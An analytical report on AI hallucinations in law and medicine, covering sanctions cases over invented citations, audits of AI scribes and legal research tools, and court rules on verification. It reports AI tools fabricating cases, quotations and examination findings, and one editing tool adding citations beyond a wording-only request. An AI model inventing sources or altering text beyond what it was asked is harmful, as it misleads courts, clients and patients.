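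Anthropic's hosted agents can retrieve a page only if both the organisation's list and the individual agent's list permit it. Suppose a law firm permits court websites and a legal database, and the person who sets up an agent permits court websites and a newspaper. The agent can then retrieve pages only from the court websites. The person setting up the agent can narrow the firm's choice but not widen it. This is a practical way to divide control, because the firm can exclude the sources it trusts least without knowing what each lawyer wants.

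A list of approved sites limits what the model can retrieve, but it doesn't stop the model from adding information from its own memory. In 2024, Microsoft warned that Copilot's summaries of web pages might include information that was not on those pages. Its early tests suggested that this happened more often with some kinds of content, including calculations, financial figures, prices and exact dates. A deployer could use these categories to decide which parts of an edit to check automatically, beginning with dates.

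What a company counts as a source also matters. Microsoft called an answer grounded if search results, its own store of checked facts or the recent conversation supported it. The conversation includes the chatbot's earlier replies, so an invention in one reply could count as support for repeating it later. A lawyer who chose a grounded mode would probably assume that its answers relied on documents the chatbot hadn't written.

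## Case reports: editing requests that came back with invented content

Several lawyers have told courts that they asked an AI tool only to improve or format a brief, then filed it without noticing that the tool had added or altered citations. Court orders and news reports describe what each lawyer asked for, what the tool returned and how the error was discovered, but the account of the request usually comes from someone hoping to avoid punishment.

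### A chatbot mistaken for a search engine

The best-documented case involved legal research rather than editing. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he tried ChatGPT for the first time. Schwartz testified that he had assumed it was "like a super search engine".

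Schwartz gave the court his chat history. He first asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. Its answer supported this in general terms but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up. In the requests Castel quotes from this stage, Schwartz never asked whether any such case existed. One invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint that he had been refused boarding.

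Avianca's lawyers told the court two weeks later that they could not find most of the cases. The judge could not find several of them either, and in April he ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz did not admit using ChatGPT until 25 May, although he had already looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it.

Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper. He found that Schwartz and the colleague who signed the filings had acted in bad faith, largely because they made misleading statements to the court and stood by the cases after others questioned them. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, records a joint penalty of $5,000 for the two lawyers and their firm. Schwartz's mistaken belief about ChatGPT may explain the original filing, but it cannot explain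 why he took almost three months to admit where the cases had come from.

Schwartz mistook a chatbot for a search engine, and that kind of mistake is easier to make now that search engines display AI-generated answers. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, a blog post by guestposter (2026), quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an invented precedent. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search, so she may have been using an actual search engine. Two High Court judges called her explanation of how she came to rely on it "unsatisfactory".

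Tools made for lawyers can cause similar confusion. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight court filings had cited non-existent authorities. The lawyer who used the AI said she had believed, mistakenly, that it was connected to her firm's subscription to the legal database Westlaw and had checked the citations.

### Briefs sent for editing

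In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California leasing agent sued over unpaid wages and commissions, lost, and appealed. APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025) reprints the opinion, in which the appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in her lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases were real but did not contain the quoted words. For example, the brief attributed a passage on "frivolous litigation tactics" to a 1989 decision that concerns a claim for attorney fees and contains neither the word "frivolous" nor the word "tactics".

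Her lawyer gave two accounts of what he had asked AI to do. In his written response, he said he had relied on it "to support citation of legal issues". At the hearing, he said he had written the drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, checked the results for errors with other AI tools, and filed them without reading them. The first account suggests he wanted citations, and the second an edit. The opinion doesn't quote his requests, which might have shown what he wanted.

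The other tools were Claude, Gemini and Grok. Mixon goes too far in concluding, in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, that AI cannot verify AI, since the automatic judge that Wadhwa and colleagues used caught most false links. But *Noland* does show that running a brief through three more chatbots is no substitute for looking up the cases.

The opposing lawyers apparently missed the inventions until the court raised them. The court fined the leasing agent's lawyer $10,000 and sent its opinion to the State Bar. It declined to make him compensate the other side, partly because its lawyers had not reported the problem.

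*Green Building Initiative v. Green Globe* (2025), a trademark case in Oregon, is a clearer example of an editing request. According to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*, a senior associate at the law firm Buchalter pasted parts of a brief into Microsoft Copilot and told it to improve the writing. The firm said he had wanted only "wordsmithing" and did not know that Copilot had inserted cases. The judge called one citation "totally fake" and the other "almost real" because a case of that name existed in a state court but not in the federal court cited.

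Buchalter had already prohibited AI tools that its committee had not approved, and it then blocked them on its computers. It also wrote off its fees for the document, and the firm and the associate together offered to donate $5,000 to a legal charity. The judge was satisfied with these steps and imposed no formal sanction.

Errors appeared in filings for two cases before the Connecticut Supreme Court, *Kosel Equity v. MacGregor* and *TOV Realty v. Suarez*. *Kosel* concerned a landlord's attempt to evict a tenant who had objected to a rent increase. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Kosel Equity, LLC v. MacGregor*, the landlord's lawyers told the court that they had done their research in Lexis, a legal database, and written the brief before using ChatGPT to organise and format it and bring it within the word limit. *Attys Regret Unnoticed ChatGPT Errors In Conn. Court Filings* (Read, 2026)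 adds that they also wanted help with duplicate passages.

Formatting alone can't meet a word limit, so the model has to delete or rewrite something. A long quotation is an obvious place to save words, unless somebody has told the model to leave quotations alone. The lawyers said the AI had "intuitively made changes to the brief" and that they had not noticed.

They discovered the errors on 10 February 2026, while reading a brief that legal aid groups had filed in support of the other side, and reported themselves the next day. Government Technology's *Connecticut Supreme Court Asked to Dismiss Case Due to AI* gives an example from the brief, which said that one quoted phrase appeared neither in the cited case nor in any other court's writing. The brief also pointed out that such errors are hard to find in a 60-page brief and that people without lawyers may lack the time to look for them.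 The groups asked the court to dismiss the landlord's appeal. InternetUA's *ChatGPT вигадав судові рішення, а адвокат подав їх до суду* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a Connecticut newspaper, says that Yale law students had found the invented citations.

In summer 2026, the court ordered one of the lawyers to take six hours of legal education, three of them on generative AI. He and his firm each had to give $1,000 to an organisation that trains lawyers to use generative AI. Law360's *Conn. Justices Order Education For Atty Who Missed AI Flubs* says the court attributed seven errors to negligence.

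Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the defendants in a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, found fabricated quotations and invented statements of law in the plaintiffs' brief. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying its citations, and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

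### Whether these were mode errors

In the Avianca case, Schwartz misunderstood what kind of tool ChatGPT was. He was not confused about which of its settings was on, so his mistake was not a mode error.

The State Farm case may come closer, because some legal tools, like Protégé, have a setting for this. If the lawyer's platform offered a Westlaw connection that nobody had switched on, she made an ordinary mode error. If it never offered one, she misunderstood the product much as Schwartz did.

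The editing cases are mode errors only in a loose sense. The Oregon and Connecticut lawyers asked for better wording and assumed that the tool would change only the wording, though nobody had set that limit. They did not report selecting a "wording only" setting and then losing track of it. They did lack mode awareness, since they did not know what the tool might do to their citations. A clear label on the screen would have helped them only if the tool also had a setting that reliably prevented additions.

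The cases are therefore a reason to offer such a setting, but they cannot be used to estimate the rate of mode errors needed for the decision model, because they do not show how many lawyers asked for an edit and got one.

### Misunderstanding, carelessness and excuses

A lawyer facing punishment has an obvious reason to say that the tool changed the text without his knowledge. The claim can be true, so it helps to look for evidence besides his word.

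A record made at the time is the best evidence. Schwartz's chat history shows what he asked for and when ChatGPT began to produce cases. In editing cases, courts could ask for the same kind of record, along with the draft from before the edit to check whether a false quotation was already there. Direct questions can help too. Schwartz had said in writing that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but when the judge questioned him at the hearing, he admitted that his only other research had been a failed attempt to use the firm's usual service.

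Of the editing cases, the Connecticut case has the strongest evidence of a real misunderstanding. According to InternetUA, the court accepted that ChatGPT had added or changed citations without the lawyer's knowledge. However, Cousins writes in *Connecticut Supreme Court Reckons With AI Hallucinations* that the lawyers admitted using generative AI in Lexis for research as well as ChatGPT for formatting. If so, some errors could have entered before the formatting, although the court blamed ChatGPT.

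The account of the Oregon case comes from the law firm, and the judge's satisfaction with the firm's remedies does not show that he tested every detail. The account is still believable because it is specific and the associate took sole responsibility for the two citations. In *Noland*, the lawyer gave two different accounts, which makes it hard to know what he wanted, but the court accepted that he had not known that AI invents authorities.

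Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'* covers a case in which a lawyer said he had used the research tool Descrybe to help draft a document. Descrybe's maker replied that the tool contained only real cases and had no active generative AI that could make one up. The maker, like the lawyer, had a reputation to protect, so neither statement settles what happened without a record of what the lawyer typed.

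Some excuses are false. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes a Colorado lawyer who discovered a problem with his citations before a hearing, did not alert the court, and falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. Two federal appeals courts have since said that lawyers before them would or might have received lighter penalties if they had been more open. The prospect of a lighter penalty encourages lawyers to admit using AI, but it also gives them a reason to make their original request sound as innocent as possible.

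Misunderstanding and carelessness can also occur together. A lawyer may use an editing tool because he sincerely believes it leaves citations alone, and still be careless to file the result unread. The tool's maker or deployer could correct the misunderstanding but would find it harder to prevent the carelessness, although a product can make a proper check much shorter.

### What would have caught the inventions

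Three safeguards might have helped: the software could have listed every change, it could have left quotations and citations unchanged, or the lawyer could have checked each authority against the original. The table gives the likely result in each case, based on the reported facts.

| Case | List of changes | Locked quotations and citations | Checking by the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avianca | No help, as there was no draft to compare | No help | Yes, and his own search had failed to find one case |
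| *Noland* | Yes, if he had read it and the inventions were not in his draft | Only for quotations already in the draft | Yes |
| Green Building Initiative | Yes, it would show two new cases | No, because Copilot added the cases | Yes |
| Connecticut | Yes | For altered citations, but not for new ones | Yes, if done after the last edit |
| *Leiske* | Yes, if the errors came from the revision | Would leave false descriptions of cases | Yes |

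The problem in Oregon was two extra cases, which locking the existing quotations would not have prevented. An editing tool would also need a rule against adding authorities, and software could enforce both rules without relying on the model. It could replace each citation and quotation with a marker before sending the text to the model, restore the originals afterwards, and reject any authority that was not in the draft. *Grounded Optimization* used a similar safeguard for résumés. With both rules in place, the model could still move a real citation next to a statement that the citation does not support, or misdescribe a case in its own words.

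When a tool reorganises a 60-page brief, the list of changes can be long, and people may stop reading it. A separate list of quotations and citations that differ between the two versions would be much shorter. In the Oregon case, it would have had two entries, which the lawyer could have looked up without rereading every sentence the tool had only polished.

A check by the lawyer is the only safeguard that would have worked in all five cases, but the lawyer has to check the version that will be filed, because checking a draft gives no protection against later edits. The Connecticut lawyers said they had compared their citations with the sources in Lexis, but they then failed to notice that ChatGPT had changed the brief.

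These cases also show why it is unwise to rely on checking alone. The Oregon associate worked under a policy that required lawyers to verify AI output, but he did not fully review the final document. A tool that did not add cases during an edit would have protected his client even though he did not follow the policy. The deployer can build in that protection and still let lawyers ask for new authorities.

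### An example from medicine

AI note-taking tools for doctors present a similar risk, with much less doubt about what the user is asking for. A Canadian news item from May 2026, reposted on home.social's *#aihallucinations* page, reports that an audit of tools intended for doctors in Ontario found that they produced incorrect and incomplete information and sometimes hallucinated.

A doctor who uses such a tool wants a faithful record of what she and the patient said, so a switch between faithful and creative modes would solve little. The problem is whether the tool can produce the record everyone wants. Errors may also be harder to discover than in court. Avianca's lawyers had a strong reason to look up the cases cited against them, but a doctor's note has no opposing side to check it. If the clinic doesn't keep a recording, the doctor may have only her memory of the appointment to compare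 the note with.

### What the database of court decisions can measure

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 to find out whether they were really a problem for courts. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

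The database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Some entries record only a warning rather than a punishment.

On 12 October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American cases in the database, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In most of the lawyers' cases, the database did not identify the AI tool. Where it did, ChatGPT was the most common, but products made for lawyers also appeared. Grammarly appeared too, and for that reason *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) warns that even automated proofreading carries some risk. Vaquill AI lists no field for what the person asked the tool to do, so the database cannot show how many inventions came from editing requests.

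Nor can it give an error rate. Let *N* be the number of court filings prepared with AI in some period, *r* the share that contain an invention, and *d* the chance that a court notices the invention and writes about it. The number of recorded cases is then roughly

$$C = N \times r \times d$$

Charlotin knows *C* but none of the other three quantities. He recorded 376 cases for the third quarter of 2026. If lawyers and others made 100,000 filings with AI in that time, his count could mean that 752 of them (about 0.8 per cent) contained an invention or that 7,520 (7.5 per cent) did, depending on whether courts noticed and wrote about one in two of these filings or only one in twenty.

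Even obvious inventions can escape notice. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers apparently missed 21 false quotations. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a 2025 Georgia divorce case that APTA also reprints, a trial judge relied on two non-existent cases in an order. The husband's lawyer had cited both and appears to have drafted the order. The appeal court suspected AI but made no finding about how the cases got there. It cancelled the order and sent the wife's petition back for a new hearing. She had to go through the appeal and the new hearing because of invented cases she had never relied on.

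The quarterly counts fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, which is plausible. But under the formula, the count would have fallen by the same amount from the first quarter to the third, without any improvement in the tools, if the share of inventions that courts noticed had dropped from 50 to 41 per cent. That could happen if altered quotations and false descriptions of real cases, which are harder to spot, replaced complete inventions. Charlotin also adds older decisions as he finds them, so the figures for recent quarters may rise.

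He told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". The count supports him if he means cases that courts have identified, since 2,334 is small for several years of litigation in dozens of countries. It can't show how many inventions went undetected. To measure that, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings or tool outputs.

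## Audits: error rates of AI tools in medicine and law

Court records don't show how often AI tools make errors, but auditors can measure this by running a tool on a fixed set of questions or recordings and checking its output. Most of the audited tools were required to be faithful, either by citing sources or by recording what a doctor and patient said. Users would still have to catch the errors these tools make, even after a deployer had chosen faithfulness for them.

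### Answers that have to cite sources

*HalluHard*, released in February 2026, covers legal cases, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. In the first three subjects, the model had to cite a source for every factual claim. Another model generated two follow-up questions in the role of the user, so each conversation contained three answers. The researchers used 100 opening questions per subject and sampled up to five claims from each answer, for at most 1,500 claims per subject.

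A judge model then opened the cited sources and checked whether each one existed as cited and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either test counted as a hallucination.

| Model | Legal cases | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 48.8% |
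| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.2% |

These rates do not mean that a third or more of the cases were made up, because under the strict standard a claim also failed if its citation had the wrong year or if the source only partly supported the description. The judge also made mistakes. On about 120 claims from research questions, it agreed with two human annotators 97 per cent of the time about whether the source existed, but only 88 per cent of the time about whether it supported the claim. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better, since GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5 after only four months.

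Web search cut Opus 4.5's error rate by about two-thirds on medical guidelines but by only a quarter on legal cases. GPT-5.2's error rate on legal cases did not fall. Search was much better at preventing false references than false descriptions of sources. On research questions, it reduced the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference from 39 to 7 per cent, but 29.5 per cent of the claims still went beyond what the source supported. A lawyer who checked only that each cited case existed would miss this kind of error.

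Error rates on legal questions rose with each answer in a conversation. On research questions, models repeated between 4 and 20 per cent of the wrong references from their first answer in later ones. A lawyer who finds an invented case may therefore do better to start a new conversation.

Temperature made almost no difference, as in Roig's larger test of document questions. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed Opus 4.5's rate from 44.8 to 46.1 per cent on legal cases and from 85.6 to 84.7 per cent on medical guidelines. Omar and colleagues (2025), cited in *HalluHard*, planted false details in patient descriptions and also found no significant benefit from setting the temperature to zero.

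An audit is easier to score when its questions ask about things that don't exist, because any detailed answer must be invented. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models, and 45 of the questions named something that does not exist. But such questions may be easier for models than questions about real things. In a separate experiment, *HalluHard* found that models declined more often when asked about made-up artworks and papers than about obscure real ones. It suggests that models are more likely to guess about obscure works because they have usually encountered some trace of them.

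### Tools that write medical notes

An AI scribe, like the note-taking tools in the Ontario audit, listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them, usually on the day of the visit. They found hallucinations in 11.5 per cent of these notes and omissions in 18 per cent. One note included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. The doctors rated 9 of the 41 hallucinations as potentially serious, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. Hallucinations were therefore rarer than omissions but perhaps more dangerous, although the numbers are small.

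Two audits used scripted or simulated patient visits so that they could check the AI-written notes against a known record. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had medical residents read 11 scripts aloud to two commercial scribes and then look for errors in the 44 resulting notes. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes and one free one, and checked each note against a list of key facts. In another audit, by Asgari and colleagues, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 44 per cent of the hallucinations those doctors found could have affected diagnosis or treatment.

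| Audit | What the rate counts | Invented or added | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with at least one such error | 11.5% | 18% |
| Biro | Share of all 127 errors | 8% | 69% |
| Anderson and colleagues, four commercial scribes | Key facts | 1–2% | 13–19% |
| Anderson and colleagues, free scribe | Key facts | 7% | 34% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences | 1.47% | 3.45% |

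Much of the last row's advantage over the first comes from counting sentences instead of notes. If a note has 30 sentences and each has a 1.47 per cent chance of being invented, the chance of at least one invention is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36 per cent. The real figure would be lower if inventions cluster in a few notes. A deployer that compares products by their advertised error rates has to check that the rates use the same unit.

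The Ontario audit was broader but shallower, reviewing tests of 20 government-approved scribes on two simulated conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). All 20 made some error, and Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026) reports that nine made up information or suggested treatments nobody had discussed. Two conversations are too few to separate good products from bad. If every scribe invented something in one conversation in four, about nine of the 20 would do so at least once in two conversations, and the other 11 would have avoided it only by chance.

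According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the consultant Will Falk objected that the tests were out of date and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. His first point is fair, because the tests took place in 2024, but an audit from August 2026 shows that the problem persists.

### How the standard of review changes the rate

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026. The consultations included recorded British and American visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. A model searched the 565 notes for possible errors and kept the 5,898 it rated important. The same model and one from another company then tried to refute each possible error, and a third model settled disagreements. The 618 errors that remained appeared in 31.3 per cent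 of the notes.

Two of the products recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. In one call, the doctor said that an examination was impossible, but the note included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The scribes also invented patients' identities and dates, which might happen less in a clinic where the scribe can use the patient's record. Excluding those errors, the rate was 24.8 per cent.

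Fox and colleagues then reviewed a fifth of the notes again, using the same models but a more lenient instruction. The reviewers confirmed 79 per cent of the possible errors, up from 9.3 per cent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 per cent of these notes contained a confirmed error.

A physician who checked a sample without knowing the models' verdicts upheld 20 of the 21 errors that the models had confirmed. But the physician also reviewed nine errors that the models had rated important and then rejected, and considered all nine genuine. By a doctor's standard, the headline figure of one note in three is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. These results also mean that a vendor could report a much better or worse rate for the same product by changing one instruction to the reviewer.

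Doctors' notes are a useful comparison, because doctors also add things that nobody said. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* compared notes by the company Suki's AI scribe with notes that doctors wrote from recordings of the same 97 visits. Fox and colleagues report that its evaluators found hallucinations in 31 per cent of the scribe's notes and 20 per cent of the doctors'. The company had a stake in the result, and the evaluators answered only one yes-or-no question about hallucination. Even so, the gap of 11 percentage points is a better measure of the effect of using the scribe than the 31 per cent alone.

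A larger comparison, led by the US Veterans Health Administration, had 11 AI scribes and a group of human clinicians write notes from recordings of five simulated visits. According to NEJM Clinician, the raters did not know who had written each note, and some recordings included accents, masks or background noise. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the scribes' notes scored lower than the clinicians', especially for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. These scores measure the quality of the whole note, so they do not show how many statements were invented.

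### Whether doctors catch the errors

All these audits examined drafts, and which errors reach the patient's record depends on what the doctor corrects. Biro argues that omissions are probably harder to catch than additions, because the doctor has to remember what is missing but can read what was added. This is plausible, but an added sentence recording a normal examination may look so routine that the doctor overlooks it.

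Editing rates are only indirect evidence of whether staff catch an AI tool's errors. In the California trial, doctors left 14.9 per cent of 960 notes unedited. In an Australian trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, hospital staff accepted 58 per cent of a scribe's outputs without changes. These figures do not show that anyone missed an error, because the unedited notes may have had none. The Californian doctors found no fault with 68 per cent of the notes they evaluated.

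Anderson and colleagues cite more worrying evidence from older dictation software, where studies found errors in 4.8 to 71 per cent of the notes that doctors had signed. They add that nobody had yet systematically tested how well proofreading works for AI scribes in real clinics. Researchers could test this by keeping the recordings and comparing the draft and signed versions of each note, counting inventions and omissions separately.

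At this scale, doctors can catch most errors and still miss many. If 2.5 per cent of the 7,545 Californian notes contained a potentially serious hallucination, as in the evaluated sample, about 190 notes would have had one. Catching 80 per cent of those would still have left about 38.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial, assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to neither. Users rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies on a five-point scale, and the two scribes averaged 2.7 and 2.8, which HealthDay describes as "occasionally". Most of the inaccuracies involved omissions or wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. Doctors could report only the errors they noticed, so the ratings don't measure how many errors remained in the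 notes they signed.

### Legal research tools

In the best-known audit of commercial legal tools, Magesh and colleagues tested 2024 versions of products that retrieve legal documents before answering, from companies including Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) reports that these tools hallucinated more than 17 per cent of the time. Retrieval had clearly not solved the problem, but the figure is weak evidence of how often the same companies' products hallucinate today.

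Independent audits to replace older ones are slow to appear. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveyed the research and found that studies tested different tasks, each with the tools available at the time. A law firm choosing a product in late 2026 may therefore have to run its own test.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested research systems instead of commercial products. They combined four models with two ways of finding relevant passages: BM25, which looks for matching keywords, and E5, which looks for similar meaning. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about a national civil code. The table shows how many answers contained at least one claim that the reference material contradicted or did not support.

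| Model | GDPR, keywords | GDPR, meaning | Civil code, keywords | Civil code, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 36% | 8% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 21% | 41% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 48% | 46% | 32% |

GPT-5 did better with keyword search on both sets of questions, while GPT-4 did better with semantic search. A deployer that upgraded from GPT-4 to GPT-5 but kept using semantic search would have raised its error rate on both sets.

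Das and colleagues also give stricter rates that count only contradicted claims. These should never exceed the rates in the table, which also count unsupported claims. Yet for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the stricter rate is 16.6 per cent and the broader one is 8.3 per cent. The results are therefore unreliable for counting contradicted and unsupported claims separately.

Error rates were also high when a question contained a false assumption that the system should have rejected, especially in a further set of 142 questions written by people. For example, a lawyer might type "find authority for the rule that silence amounts to consent" when no such rule exists. A tool that accepts the assumption is more likely to misrepresent a real case to fit it.

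That kind of error is hard to count. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that auditors should check whether an authority supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and type of proceeding. A search for non-existent cases would miss a real decision that a higher court had since overruled. This standard fits what a lawyer needs, but it requires more expert judgement, and Fox and colleagues' results suggest how much error rates can vary when judgement is involved.

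### What strict settings cost

An audit that reports only inventions can give a useless tool a good score. An AI scribe that returned a blank page, for example, would invent nothing. Similarly, *HalluHard* does not count "I don't know" as a hallucination, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer more often.

Unwanted caution is harder to notice in medical notes than in the decision model, where the loss from it, *L₂*, was small because the user could see that nothing new had appeared and ask again. Two of the scribes that Anderson and colleagues tested left out a pregnant patient's allergy to aspirin, and a doctor reading the note would see no gap. In the Californian sample, nine notes had potentially serious hallucinations and seven had potentially serious omissions. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, a stricter setting that halved the first number but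 raised the second by more than about 64 per cent would do more harm than good. A deployer would have to measure both before making a scribe stricter.

However, models can be more accurate without saying less. In *HalluHard*, when GPT-5.2's reasoning effort was raised from none to high, its legal error rate fell from 46.4 to 25.7 per cent, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 647 to 920. In the test by Das and colleagues, GPT-5 with keyword search made the most claims per answer about the GDPR, nearly 18, and had the lowest error rate per claim, 1.5 per cent. But its answers were so long that a fifth of them still contained an error.

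Checking also takes time. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a medical system in which mandatory web checks cut the hallucination rate from about 10 to 3 per cent but made responses take three to five times as long. A doctor might accept that delay for a note she will read after the visit, but not for advice she needs during it.

Automatic checkers raise false alarms as well. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. With tools for looking up cases, GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found (*R*) with the share of warnings that are correct (*P*), was only 55 per cent. The formula is

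$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall of 0.844 and an *F₁* score of 0.55 imply precision of about 0.41, so roughly six in ten warnings were false. Such a checker is useful for prompting a lawyer to look up a citation, but if it deleted every citation it flagged, it would remove more good ones than bad.

### Which controls make the most difference

The table shows how much several changes affected error rates. The rates measure different things, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

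| Change | Where tested | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from 0 to 1 | Opus 4.5, legal cases | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| Examples added to the prompt | o3, Japanese bar exam | 34.7% | 30.8% |
| Reasoning effort from low to high | Opus 4.5, legal cases | 46.2% | 44.8% |
| Reasoning effort from none to high | GPT-5.2, legal cases | 46.4% | 25.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced by Opus 4.5 | Legal cases | 67.1% | 44.8% |
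| Web search added | Opus 4.5, legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Web search added | Opus 4.5, medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Search by meaning replaced by keywords | GPT-5, GDPR | 36.2% | 20.1% |

The second row comes from *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), which counted invented or misquoted laws and precedents. The improvement from adding examples was small enough to be due to chance. Supplying the text of the law along with the examples lowered the error rate for every model. The models got 66.9 per cent of their mentions of precedents wrong, compared with 14.8 per cent of their mentions of laws.

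Written instructions can prevent invention more effectively when the model already has all the information it needs, as when it rewords a text, than when it must find a case to support a claim. In the résumé experiment, an instruction not to invent removed every incident of invention that the programs detected in one model's output. The bar exam required knowledge that the tested model partly lacked, and no instruction can supply a precedent that a model never learned.

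At the *HalluHard* error rates for Opus 4.5, a legal answer with ten cited claims would contain about 4.5 faulty ones at temperature 0, 4.6 at temperature 1, and 3.3 at temperature 0 with web search. A lawyer would therefore gain more from the option to turn on search or attach her own documents than from a temperature slider. The deployer is better placed to match a model with a search method, because finding a good match takes hundreds of test questions.

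The output still needed checking under each of these controls. In law, the lowest error rate that *HalluHard* reports is about one in four cited claims, for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

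## Rules: whom medicine and law hold responsible

In the Connecticut and Oregon cases, lawyers answered to a court for what an AI tool had added to their briefs. Most current rules similarly require a professional to check a tool's output, without specifying how inventive the tool may be. Some medical rules also limit what a tool is for and what its supplier may change.

### Courts and bar associations

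The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises lawyers but does not itself bind them, because each US state writes its own rules of professional conduct. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check a tool's output depends on the tool and the task. She may need to check less if the tool is designed for legal work and her experience with it gives her good reason to rely on it. This is sensible if her trust is well founded, but the lawyer in the State Farm case trusted her tool because she wrongly believed it was connected to Westlaw.

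Some states have since adopted binding rules. New York's Part 161 took effect on 1 June 2026. According to LexBlog (2026), it lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but requires them to verify that their filings contain no fabricated material. *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (Black, 2026) adds that they must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations.

Connecticut's state judges issued Section 4-9 of their Practice Book on 23 June 2026, effective immediately. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that the rule covers anyone who uses generative AI in the "creation or editing" of a court document, including people without lawyers. These filers must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that the AI produced. A signature on a filing now certifies compliance, and the court has no duty to check.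 The state's Supreme and Appellate Courts have published their own AI rules, according to Law360's *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers On Hook For AI Errors*.

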